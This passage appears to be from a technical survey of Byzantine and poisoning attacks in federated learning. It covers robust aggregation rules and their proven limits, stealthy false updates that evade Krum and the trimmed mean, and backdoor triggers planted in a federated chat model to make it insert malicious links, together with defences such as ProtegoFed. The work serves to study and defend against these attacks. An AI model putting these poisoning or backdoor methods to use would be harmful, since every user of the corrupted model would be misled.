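Suppose the attacker sends 0.8 instead of −19, matching the value from one of the honest clients. No test of the value alone can tell the two apart. The trimmed mean drops one 0.8 and the 1.2, and the result is again 0.975. The attacker does as much damage as it did with −19, with no risk of detection. The plain average is now 0.98, slightly closer to the truth than the trimmed mean.

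An error of 0.025 hardly matters while the honest clients' updates all raise the parameter by about 1. But late in training, the honest average approaches zero while the individual updates still differ. If we subtract 1.0 from every value in the example, the honest average is 0 and the trimmed mean is −0.025. The attacker can repeat this every round, so the parameter keeps drifting down until the honest updates average 0.025, which cancels the error. Training then settles at the wrong point, and further rounds don't correct it.

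*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced a general attack that shifts every parameter by a small amount, measured in standard deviations of the honest values, so that the false update stays within the honest spread. The attack exploits earlier defences' assumption that a harmful update must lie far from the honest ones.

The size of the shift depends on how many clients the attacker controls. With 24 of 50 clients, the attacker needs two more for a majority. If all 24 send the same value and two honest clients send higher ones, the attacker's value is the median. Two of the 26 honest clients will typically be more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the honest mean, so the attacker can send a value that far above it. Baruch and colleagues calculate 1.75 because they count the two clients as a share of all 50 rather than of the 26 honest ones. The attacker doesn't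 need to see anyone else's updates, because it can estimate the mean and standard deviation by first training honestly on its own clients' data.

Krum is vulnerable for a different reason, which comes from the large number of parameters. Let each of $d$ parameters vary between honest clients with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared distance between two honest updates is then $2d\sigma^2$, because both of them deviate from the mean. An attacker who sends the mean plus $z$ standard deviations in every parameter is at an expected squared distance of

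$$d\sigma^2(1 + z^2)$$

from an honest update. For any $z$ below 1, the false update is closer to the honest clients than they are to each other. Attackers who send identical copies are also at distance zero from one another, which lowers their scores further. Krum then prefers a false update to all the honest ones.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues corrupted 20% of 51 clients and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. The model lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum, 45% under a variant of the trimmed mean, and 52% under Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then a trimmed mean. Plain averaging lost only 28%, the least of the four, because the many honest updates diluted the shift. But averaging is not a safe defense, since a single additional attacker could dominate the average by sending a huge vector. The models were small image classifiers, and the data on all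 clients came from the same distribution, which should have made false updates easier to notice.

The same method can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Using 24% of the clients and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, the attackers trained the CIFAR-10 model to misclassify images with a bright square in one corner. The model misclassified 81% to 95% of such images under the three robust rules and 7% under averaging. In another test, which used handwritten digits and larger shifts, the backdoor worked every time under averaging.

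Attackers can reverse the direction of training. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the honest average is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. If the server takes the median of the five values, it gets −0.1, which came from an honest client but has the opposite sign to the honest average.

Byzantine attacks are hard to stop because a filter has to accept the differences between honest clients' updates, and attackers can keep their own updates within the same range. Honest deviations go in many directions and mostly cancel in the average, but attackers can choose deviations that all push the same way across millions of parameters. The fast gradient sign method works similarly, making many tiny changes to an input whose effects add up.

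Attackers have less room to act when honest clients' gradients differ less from one another. Some of the variation is random, because each client computes its gradient on a small batch of examples. Clients can reduce this randomness with momentum, which means sending a running average of their gradients over many rounds. Momentum does not remove the variation caused by real differences between the clients' data.

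### What a robust rule guarantees

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, express the quality of a rule as a single number. A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n - f$ clients,

$$\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over $S$. The left side is the squared error of the rule if $S$ is the honest group. The right side is $\kappa$ times the variance within that group. The inequality must hold for every $S$ because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. A smaller $\kappa$ means a better guarantee.

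For the trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues proved that

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right).$$

With ten clients and one attacker, $\kappa$ is about 0.84. The honest updates in the example have a variance of about 0.0133, so the result is guaranteed to be within $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.0133} \approx 0.11$ of the honest average. The actual error was 0.025. With three attackers among the ten clients, $\kappa$ rises to about 7.9, and the bound for the same variance rises to about 0.32. The table compares the rules for ten clients, using the altered version of Krum.

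| Rule | $\kappa$ | One attacker | Three attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 0.84 | 7.9 | 36 |
| Median, geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 5.1 | 12.3 | 36 |
| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 6.8 | 10.5 | 18 |
| Limit for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.125 | 0.75 | 2 |

The values for the named rules are proven upper limits on the error, so a rule with a higher value does not always perform worse. The last row is a lower limit on the error of any rule.

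No aggregation rule works once half the clients may be Byzantine, even if the honest clients all send the same value. Suppose five of ten clients send 0, the other five send 1, and up to five may be Byzantine. The right answer is 0 if the first five are honest and 1 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it cannot tell which answer is right.

Some error is unavoidable if even one client may be Byzantine. Suppose nine clients send 0 and one sends 1. The nine may be all the honest clients, so a robust rule must return 0. But the client that sent 1 may be honest and one of the others Byzantine. The honest average is then 1/9, and returning 0 ignores an honest client with unusual data.

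When attackers make up a tiny share of the clients, the trimmed mean has a clear advantage over the median. Suppose 500 honest clients send −1, another 500 send 1, and one attacker sends 1. The honest average is 0, but the median of all 1,001 values is 1, while the trimmed mean is about 0.001. Allouah and colleagues proved that $\kappa$ is at least 1/3 for the median, the geometric median and Krum, however small the attackers' share.

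They also found a remedy, nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates, including the update itself. In the example with 1,001 clients, every −1 becomes 0 and every 1 becomes 0.002, so the median is 0.002. In general, mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$. This helps greatly when $f$ is small compared with $n$, but for the median with one attacker among ten clients, the formula gives 5.4, which is no better than the 5.1 without mixing.

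### Why differences between honest clients weaken the guarantee

The guarantee limits the error to a multiple of the honest variance, so it weakens as honest clients differ more. Let $L_H$ be the average loss of the honest clients and $G^2$ an upper limit on how much their gradients vary around their average. If each honest client sends one exact gradient per round, Allouah and colleagues show that after $T$ rounds the server can pick a model $\hat{w}$ with

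$$\|\nabla L_H(\hat{w})\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4C\,(L_H(w_0) - L^*)}{T}.$$

Here $w_0$ is the starting model, $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $C$ measures how fast the gradient can change. A gradient of zero would mean the honest clients have no common direction left in which to improve the model. The last term shrinks as training goes on, but the term $4\kappa G^2$ does not, and corresponds to the constant drift in the one-parameter example. If all the honest clients have the same data, $G$ is 0 and training can succeed despite the attackers. Otherwise, every method leaves an error on the order of $\frac{f}{n}G^2$ in the worst case.

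Text can make these differences large. Suppose three honest clients each use a rare word that the other two never use, and each client's update changes only the parameters for its own word. Their updates for the three words are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Averaging them changes the parameters for each word by 1/3. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns none of the words.

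The variance in Allouah and colleagues' definition is a sum over all parameters, so it usually grows with model size. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) instead limits the variance in any single direction. Under this limit, the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean grows with $\sqrt{d}$, but that of the best rules does not. For the two LoRA matrices with 65,536 entries in total, $\sqrt{d}$ is 256. Fine-tuning fewer parameters can therefore make robust aggregation easier as well as reduce communication.

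### Are such attackers realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, argue that most of this research assumes attackers who could not exist in practice. In earlier papers on attacks that degrade the whole model, the attacker typically controls 20% to 50% of the clients. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a realistic attacker could poison the data on at most 0.1% of phones and send false updates from at most 0.01%.

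The estimate for false updates is lower because the attacker has to break into each phone's software, while poisoning the data requires much less access. Still, 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. At the paper's price of about $25 for a cheap phone, the devices alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much control over phones could earn more by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a larger share of phones, but would probably also control the server, which would make robust aggregation useless.

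Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks at these lower rates on two image datasets and one of shopping records. With robust rules, the models lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy. Norm-bounding, which shortens any update longer than a limit $\tau$ to length $\tau$ and then averages, did about as well as more complicated rules. With a limit of 1.2 in the earlier example, −19 becomes −1.2 and the average is 0.78, which is too low but has the right sign. Norm-bounding needs far less computation than Krum, which compares every pair of clients' updates. Limiting how many examples each client could contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

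They also argue that plain averaging is much safer on phones than earlier papers believed, but their evidence for this is weaker. On handwritten characters spread over 34,000 clients, the paper puts the accuracy lost when 0.01% of clients send false updates at 10 percentage points in its introduction but about 2 in its results. It also measures the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that did well early and that an attacker then ruined would still count as accurate.

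The result for averaging also depends on the server choosing few clients per round. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, only one round in 200 includes an attacker. With 6,500 phones per round, as in the Japanese Gboard model, about 48% of rounds would include at least one. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that choosing more clients makes false updates more damaging under plain averaging. Limiting the length of updates removes most of this danger, and phone systems that clip updates for privacy already do this.

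The low estimates also assume that the operator can keep out fake clients. That assumption is reasonable for an app that can check whether it runs on a genuine phone, but much less certain for internet projects that accept unvetted contributors, where one person might register many machines.

### Turning false updates into false data

Another reply to the objection is that attackers may not need to send false updates, because poisoned data can have the same effect. The 2022 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues proves this for one class of systems. It concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client $k$ has its own model $\theta_k$ and all clients share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

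$$\sum_k L_k(\theta_k, D_k) + \lambda \sum_k \|\rho - \theta_k\|^2,$$

where $D_k$ is client $k$'s data and the second sum keeps the clients' models close to the shared one. The theorem also covers some other ways of keeping them close.

It states that, for any target model, a client can steer $\rho$ to the target by sending false gradients if and only if it can bring $\rho$ as close to the target as it likes by choosing false data. Several conditions apply:

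- The loss of each client is convex, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- A client that supplies enough honest data ends up with a personal model as close as it likes to the one that generated the data.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The false gradients settle down to a fixed vector over time.

The proof turns the false gradients into a false model and then into false data. Let $g$ be the vector to which the false gradients converge and $\theta^\dagger$ the target. If the attacker's personal model is $\theta$, the last term of the loss contributes the gradient $2\lambda(\rho - \theta)$. The attacker wants this to equal $g$ when $\rho = \theta^\dagger$, so it chooses

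$$\theta = \theta^\dagger - \frac{g}{2\lambda}.$$

The attacker then uses this model to label many examples. By the condition on personal models, ordinary training on those examples brings the attacker's personal model close to $\theta$. From then on, the client follows the protocol exactly and has the same effect as one that sends $g$.

For linear regression, a single false example is enough, though it must be so extreme that a simple check could detect it. In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest clients had 6,000 examples each. The attacker wanted the shared model to label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and so on, and succeeded with 2,000 false examples. A version of the attack with false gradients failed when the system used the plain distance $\|\rho - \theta_k\|$ instead of its square, because this limits each client's influence. The geometric median limits influence in the same way.

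Language models generally don't meet the theorem's conditions. A deep network can compute the same function with different parameters, so the data don't determine a unique set of parameters. LoRA has this problem too, since $(BM)(M^{-1}A) = BA$ for any invertible matrix $M$. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the theorem can still apply if clients train only the last layer. The attacker would then need inputs that produce specific values in the layer below, which is harder with text because the attacker can choose only whole tokens.

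Some evidence extends beyond convex models. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, started from harmful gradients and searched for training examples that would produce them. In a worst-case setting, they reduced neural networks to random guessing by poisoning as little as 1% of the data. Data poisoning can thus do far more harm than the label swapping that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested.

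These results matter for systems that prevent false updates but accept data from users, such as Google's newer training inside sealed processors. Poisoned data can be harder to challenge than a false update, because a client can show its full dataset and prove that it trained correctly, and text that looks like an attack may be how an honest minority writes. The limits on robust rules also apply to data poisoning. In personalised systems, no algorithm can protect the shared model once half the clients may poison their data. When $f$ of the $n$ clients are attackers, and $f$ is less than half of $n$, the unavoidable error is $f/(n-f)$ times the largest difference between honest clients' models. With one attacker among ten clients, that is 1/9 of the difference.

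### Whether the stronger defence is worth its cost

If real attackers mostly poison data, a defence against arbitrary updates might seem excessive. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compared the best results possible against each kind of attack. They studied losses whose gradient is always large when the loss is far above its minimum, which is true of some non-convex functions as well as many convex ones. Let $\zeta^2$ limit how much honest clients' gradients differ and $\mu$ measure how steep the loss is. Data poisoning alone can force an error of the order of

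$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

The trimmed mean combined with momentum achieves an error of the same order even against arbitrary updates. For these losses, defending against the stronger attack increases the server's worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

This comparison concerns the loss on the training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found that arbitrary updates can harm performance on new data more than data poisoning does. They measured how much the trained model can change when one honest example changes, since a model that depends heavily on single examples may do badly on new ones. For convex losses, data poisoning adds on the order of $f/(n-f)$ to this sensitivity. Arbitrary updates add at least on the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ when a third or more of the clients are Byzantine. They have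 no comparable lower bound for smaller shares, so it is not known whether a similar gap exists there.

The proof uses a rule that averages the set of $n - f$ updates with the least variance. Suppose $n = 10$ clients send updates and $f = 4$ of them are Byzantine. Three honest clients send 1 and three send −1, so the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. The attackers all send 2.06. The six values with the least variance are then the attackers' four values and two of the honest 1s, with a variance of 0.25. The server averages these and gets 1.71. The attackers can also watch the training and change their updates if they detect the effect of one altered honest example. A client that poisons its data before training begins can't react to what happens during training.

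### A few institutions

The shares of compromised clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic apply to phones. In a group of ten hospitals, one compromised hospital is 10% of the clients, a thousand times the 0.01% they consider realistic for phones sending false updates. It also takes part in every round, because small groups usually train with all their members.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates from institutions unlikely because institutions sign contracts, employ professional staff to maintain their software, and would risk legal liability. An outsider would have to break in and keep access throughout training, which is harder than stealing data once. In their experiments, data poisoning had no effect when clients were institutions, even with plain averaging, but they assumed that only a small percentage of the institutions' users supplied false data. The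 experiments don't test cases where an entire institution is compromised or uploads faulty updates because of a software error.

Small groups also get weaker guarantees. The original Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, so it would not cover the four US cancer centres that combine LoRA matrices. To tolerate one attacker there, the trimmed mean would drop two of the four values for each parameter, and its $\kappa$ would be 4.5. With the three nuclear weapons laboratories, it would drop two of three values and $\kappa$ would be 12. Hospitals with different patients send different updates, so the variance among honest updates, which $\kappa$ multiplies, may be large.

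Robust aggregation is harder when clients have unequal amounts of data. If three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples, FedAvg gives the largest 60% of the weight. A robust rule that kept these weights would fail if that client were compromised, because it has more than half of the total weight. The server could instead weight all three clients equally, but then an example held by the smallest client would have six times as much influence as one held by the largest.

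## How the two threat models differ and where they meet

An adversarial perturbation changes the input to a trained model, while a Byzantine attack changes the model itself. Most other differences between the two threat models follow from this.

| | Adversarial perturbation | Byzantine attack |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of attack | After training, when the model receives an input | During training, when a client uploads its update |
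| What the attacker controls | One input | The whole update of each malicious client |
| Limit on the attacker | Size or kind of change to the input | Number of clients |
| Typical goal | One wrong label or one forbidden answer | A useless model, or chosen errors on some inputs |
| Knowledge needed | The final parameters, a close copy of them, or many queries | The current parameters; an estimate of the honest updates helps |
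| Who is harmed | Whoever the answer to that query affects | Everyone who uses the model |
| How long the harm lasts | One query, though the attacker can repeat it | Until later training removes it or the server restores an older model |
| Where a defender can see it | In inputs and outputs, where the model runs | In the uploads, and in tests of the new model |

### What separates the two attackers

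The two attacks come at different stages, but the distinction is less clear when a system keeps training on what its users type. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Vassilev and colleagues count this as poisoning, although the attackers only sent messages. A federated phone keyboard also learns from typed text, so the same sentence can be an input first and a training example later.

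Both threat models have to limit the attacker, because otherwise no defence could work. An attacker who could change an input in any way could replace it entirely, and one who controlled every client could train a different model. The two limits have different units, such as 8/255 of a pixel's range for an adversarial perturbation and one client in ten for a Byzantine attack, so we can't say in general which attacker is stronger.

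Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by what they damage. An attack on availability makes the model useless or too slow, an attack on integrity makes it produce the errors the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts information. Perturbations usually damage integrity, though some damage availability, such as inputs that make a model use so much time and energy that other users have to wait. Byzantine clients can damage either. For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth category, misuse, which covers jailbreaks and other prompts that get around a developer's restrictions. A hidden instruction that makes a model mislead its user still counts as an attack on integrity.

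A federated client has its own copy of the model, so it can prepare both attacks. It can send a false update without any information about future inputs, but to perturb an input it also needs some way to get text to the victim's model.

A perturbed input affects only the people who depend on the model's answer, such as a patient whose referral letter it misreads. An attacker can send the same string to many users of identical models, but has to deliver it each time. A malicious update that the server accepts reaches every client with the next model, without further action by the attacker.

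If the attacker has only pushed the parameters in a bad direction, honest clients tend to undo that damage in later rounds. Vassilev and colleagues report that models lose most backdoors if the malicious clients stop taking part regularly. Backdoors last longer in the parameters that the model uses least. If an attack comes in the last round before release, no honest training follows to undo it.

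A defender can look for perturbed inputs only where the model runs. In federated learning, the model often runs on the clients' own machines, so a hospital can screen the letters it receives, but the server cannot see them. False updates, by contrast, pass through the server, which can compare or test them.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind. The server keeps a small set of trusted data and measures the loss of each client's model on it. It then splits the clients into low-loss and high-loss groups and averages only the low-loss models. The method needs just one honest client besides the server. Because the trusted data give the server independent evidence, the method can work even when most clients are malicious, which a rule that only compares updates cannot do.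 The experiments used ten clients with similar image data, and the attackers did not coordinate. The test can also miss a model that does well on the trusted data but fails on a few inputs the attacker has chosen.

### Two different worst cases

Each attacker solves a maximisation problem, but over different variables:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Perturbation:} \quad & \max_{d \in T(x)} \; L\big(f_w(x+d),\, y\big) \\[4pt]
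\text{Byzantine attack:} \quad & \max_{u_1, \dots, u_f} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_{w(u)}(x),\, y\big)\Big], \qquad w(u) = w + F(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_{n-f}, u_1, \dots, u_f).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the perturbation problem, the parameters $w$ are fixed, and the attacker chooses $d$ for a particular input $x$. In the Byzantine problem, the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged and chooses the false updates $u_1, \dots, u_f$, which the server's rule $F$ combines with the honest ones to produce new parameters $w(u)$. The attacker doesn't know which inputs the model will receive later, so the objective is an average over inputs. An attacker who wants errors only on certain inputs would average over those instead. The formula covers one round, but in practice the attacker chooses new updates every round.

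A guarantee against either attacker does not imply one against the other. If training leads every honest client to exactly the earlier linear model, with 1,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the honest updates are identical and have zero variance. Under the definition by Allouah and colleagues, a robust rule must then return the honest result exactly, whatever the attackers send. Yet anyone can still shift the model's score by 1.0 by changing each input number by 0.01, because robust aggregation preserves the honest model's sensitivity to small input changes.

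The opposite case can occur in a model with one parameter, $w = 1$, that labels each input by the sign of $wx$. The inputs are 1 and −1, and an attacker may move an input by at most 0.5, which is too little to change any label. Ten clients then continue the training with plain averaging. Nine send an update of 0 because the model already fits their data, and the tenth sends −20. The average update is −2, so $w$ becomes −1 and the model gets every input wrong. The allowed perturbations still cannot change any of its labels.

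Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof, have the same restriction. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most frequent answer. If that answer wins clearly enough, no change below a certain size can alter the result. Vassilev and colleagues note that the method typically certifies only some test inputs. A certificate also applies to one fixed set of parameters, so it no longer holds once an update changes them.

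Certified defences against data poisoning work on the training set. Some train separate models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions, which limits how many models a few poisoned examples can affect. Their guarantee doesn't cover changes to test inputs. BagFlip adds noise to both training and test examples to defend against attackers who can change both.

### Names that hide the difference

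Researchers call both attacks adversarial because both involve an adversary. Kritharakis and colleagues use "adversarial (Byzantine) attacks" to mean attacks by clients that interfere with training. Later they use "Byzantine" more narrowly, for clients that reverse the signs of their updates or add noise to them. They describe clients that swap the labels in their training data as data poisoners.

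The meaning of "adversarial" can change even within a single paper. *FedEAT* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines a defence against false updates with one against perturbed inputs. Its review of earlier work describes adversarial attacks as manipulation of local updates, but in its threat model the adversary adds a small perturbation to the input of a trained model.

"Robust" is ambiguous for the same reason. It can describe a federated model that malicious clients can't corrupt or one that perturbed inputs can't fool, and Pang and colleagues also use it for resistance to poor data and to differences between clients. "Targeted" is ambiguous too. A targeted attack on a chatbot's input aims to produce a particular response, while targeted poisoning aims to change the model's output on a few chosen inputs.

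NIST's 2025 taxonomy offers clearer terms, because each is defined by what the attacker changes. Evasion changes the input to a trained model, so an adversarial perturbation is an evasion attack. Data poisoning changes the training examples, and model poisoning changes the parameters directly, which a malicious client does through its update.

These terms don't fit federated language models perfectly. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion only for predictive models, such as classifiers. For generative models, they class jailbreaks as "direct prompting" and a third party's hidden instructions as "indirect prompt injection". They discuss malicious clients under predictive models, and their index lists model poisoning of generative models only as a supply-chain attack, in which a supplier tampers with a model or its components. The definition of model poisoning still fits a malicious client that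 helps train a chatbot.

Unlike NIST's terms, "Byzantine" covers accidental faults as well as deliberate attacks. "Model poisoning" is the better term for a deliberate attack, and "Byzantine" is the better term for a guarantee that holds whether the fault is accidental or deliberate.

### Backdoors need both training and input

Someone who plants a backdoor has to corrupt the training and later get the trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. If $t$ is the trigger, $x \oplus t$ the input with the trigger in it, $w'$ the corrupted parameters and $y'$ the planted output, the attacker wants

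$$f_{w'}(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f_{w'}(x \oplus t) = y'$$

for as many inputs $x$ as possible.

A backdoor trigger resembles an adversarial perturbation because both are limited changes to the input that cause an error. An attacker finds a perturbation by searching for a weakness that ordinary training left in the model, but creates a backdoor by choosing a trigger and then training the model to respond to it. The trigger can therefore be an ordinary phrase that works for many inputs, and the attacker doesn't need the model's final parameters.

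*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines backdoors in federated instruction tuning where no client is malicious. The attackers are users who plant poisoned text in the data that clients collect, such as chat histories, and the clients then train on it honestly. This form of data poisoning is unusual because the poison can reach every client, which leaves the server no clean majority to rely on.

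In the main experiment, 25 clients fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions. They used LoRA with rank 4 and trained for 100 rounds. The researchers used four sets of questions and poisoned 10% of the examples on each client. For three of the sets, each client had 200 examples, 20 of them poisoned. A poisoned example contained a trigger in the prompt and, in the answer, a sentence telling the user to click on a malicious link. There were four kinds of trigger:

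- a meaningless token such as "cf";
- a fixed sentence about having watched a 3D film;
- several words that had to appear in different parts of the prompt;
- the style of the Bible, in which the attackers rewrote the text.

The attack counted as successful if the model's output exactly matched the planted one. The table gives success rates on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, and one contrasting result from NQ, whose questions come with passages of text.

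| Questions and trigger | No defence | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA, meaningless token | 78.2% | 74.2% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA, fixed sentence | 94.3% | 92.1% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA, several words | 48.0% | 13.2% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 0% |
| FreebaseQA, Bible style | 99.9% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 0% |
| NQ, Bible style | 99.3% | 18.9% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 0% |

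The robust rules mostly failed, as we would expect from their guarantee that the output will be close to the average of the honest updates. All 25 clients here were honest, but they had all trained on the backdoor, so that average contained it. The rules did help in some cases, most clearly with the Bible-style trigger on NQ, but a server operator who doesn't know which trigger the attacker used can't rely on these exceptions.

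Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed the attack either. On WebQA, another of the question sets, the meaningless token worked 98% of the time, yet the corrupted model answered 46.4% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 45.9% for a model trained on clean data. On FreebaseQA the corrupted model scored 2.7 points lower than the clean one, a difference that a server without a clean model for comparison would probably not detect.

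ProtegoFed removes poisoned examples before training starts. It relies on the fact that a backdoor links many different inputs to one output. This is a simpler pattern than answering each question correctly, and networks learn it faster. Zhao and colleagues look for traces of it in the gradients of individual examples, in three steps:

1. Each client computes a gradient for every example it holds, using only the LoRA matrix $B$ in the last layer. It converts the gradient into a sum of slow and fast waves, where the backdoor pattern stands out more, and then groups similar examples together.
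2. Each client sends the server the average of its largest group. The server groups these averages in turn and sends back the centre of the largest group, which should represent clean data.
3. Each client adds this centre to its own examples and groups them again. It trains only on the examples that end up in the same group as the centre.

The exchange with the server helps because a single client has too few examples to group them reliably. GraCeFul, a similar filter that each client ran on its own, found only 68% of the poisoned WebQA examples containing the meaningless token, and the attack still worked 80% of the time. Even a few missed examples can be enough, since backdoor behaviour started to appear in a separate test when about 2% of each client's examples were poisoned.

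ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell to zero for all 16 combinations of question set and trigger. The filtering added about 13 seconds before training. On entirely clean data, it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

These results depend on what the attacker does. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. The assumption behind ProtegoFed is that the backdoor leaves a recognisable pattern in the gradients. To test this, Zhao and colleagues disguised the backdoor by linking one trigger to four different outputs. The filter found only 62% of the poisoned examples, but the disguised attack worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. They argue that any disguise will weaken the backdoor,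 though one failed attempt is weak evidence for such a general claim.

The filter also fails if poisoned examples dominate the data on all clients, and a malicious client can skip it. When 40% of the clients were malicious, the honest ones still found more than 99% of their own poisoned examples. The malicious clients kept uploading backdoored updates, so the server needed a second filter to remove them.

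### Dishonest answers in federated inference

The two problems also meet in federated inference, where there is no shared model. Each client trains its own model and keeps it. The server sends each query to all clients and combines their answers into one. Companies may prefer this when their models are trade secrets. A server can also combine the answers of several existing language models this way.

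Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, study classifiers, where an answer is a list of probabilities for the possible classes. For each query, up to $f$ of the $n$ clients may return false probabilities, and different clients may do so each time. Let $H(x)$ be a table with one column per client, containing their honest answers to query $x$, and let $\psi$ be the server's method for turning the table into a single class. The attackers look for a change $V$ to the table that makes the result wrong:

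$$\max_{V:\ \text{at most } f \text{ columns changed}} \mathbf{1}\{\psi(H(x) + V) \neq y\}.$$

The expression $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the final class is wrong and 0 otherwise. This is an adversarial-example problem in which the table of answers is the input. The server's method is fixed and each attack affects one query, as with a perturbation, but the limit is on the number of clients the attacker can corrupt, as in a Byzantine attack. Each false column must still consist of probabilities that add up to 1, so an attacker can't overwhelm the other clients by submitting an enormous number.

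If the server averages the answers with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean and picks the class with the highest probability, it can pick a different class even when the result is close to the honest average. Suppose the honest average for three classes is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the robust rule returns (0.49, 0.50, 0.01). The two are only 0.014 apart, but the server now picks the second class instead of the first. During training, an error of this size in one update would hardly matter.

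Dhasade and colleagues prove when the trimmed mean is safe. Let the margin be the gap between the two highest probabilities in the average of the honest answers, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the clients' answers for the class on which they differ most. The attackers can't change the result if

$$\text{margin} \ge 2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa n}{n-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)\sigma,$$

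where $\kappa$ is the trimmed mean's robustness coefficient. With 17 clients and 4 attackers, $\kappa$ is about 3.9 and the margin must be at least $5.6\sigma$. If the average gives the top class 70% and the next one 20%, $\sigma$ can be at most about 0.09. The guarantee therefore covers queries on which the clients largely agree, and they agree less when they have trained on different data.

A server can also train a small neural network to combine the clients' answers, and can use adversarial training to protect it. This is difficult because any four of the 17 clients might be attackers. If the order of the clients mattered, there would be 61,489 ways to choose and arrange between one and four attackers. Dhasade and colleagues used a DeepSet network, which processes each answer separately, averages the results and processes the average. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the clients,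 which leaves 3,213 possible groups of attackers. For each training example, they sampled 300 groups and used 50 gradient steps to find harmful answers for each one. After training, they replaced the average inside the network with a trimmed mean. The finished system combines adversarial training, a defence against perturbations, with trimming, a defence against Byzantine clients.

They tested it with 17 clients, 4 of them corrupted. The tasks included sorting photographs into 100 classes (CIFAR-100) and sorting news texts by topic with a small language model (AG-News). The table gives accuracy under the most harmful of five attacks, with the standard deviation over five runs.

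| Protection of the DeepSet network | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% ± 3.1 | 76.4% ± 1.9 |
| Trimmed mean only | 67.0% ± 0.7 | 76.7% ± 2.2 |
| Adversarial training only | 65.1% ± 0.8 | 76.7% ± 0.9 |
| Both | 68.0% ± 0.8 | 77.5% ± 1.2 |

Accuracy under attack rose from 47.4% to 68.0% on the photographs, though either protection alone produced most of that gain. On the news texts it rose only from 76.4% to 77.5%, which is within the reported spread, so the results for these five attacks don't clearly show that the protections help with text.

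The comparison leaves out projected gradient descent because the adversarially trained networks were trained against it. In a separate comparison with fixed rules that includes this attack, the best fixed rule, the trimmed mean, fell to 55.3% on the news texts, while the fully protected network's worst result was 77.5%. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures were 44.9% and 49.6%. The large advantage on text comes from the attack used in training. The protected network scored 83.2% against that attack, and its worst result came from a much simpler one. Giving the attacker three times as many gradient steps made almost no difference, but an attacker who studied the defence might find a different method that works better.

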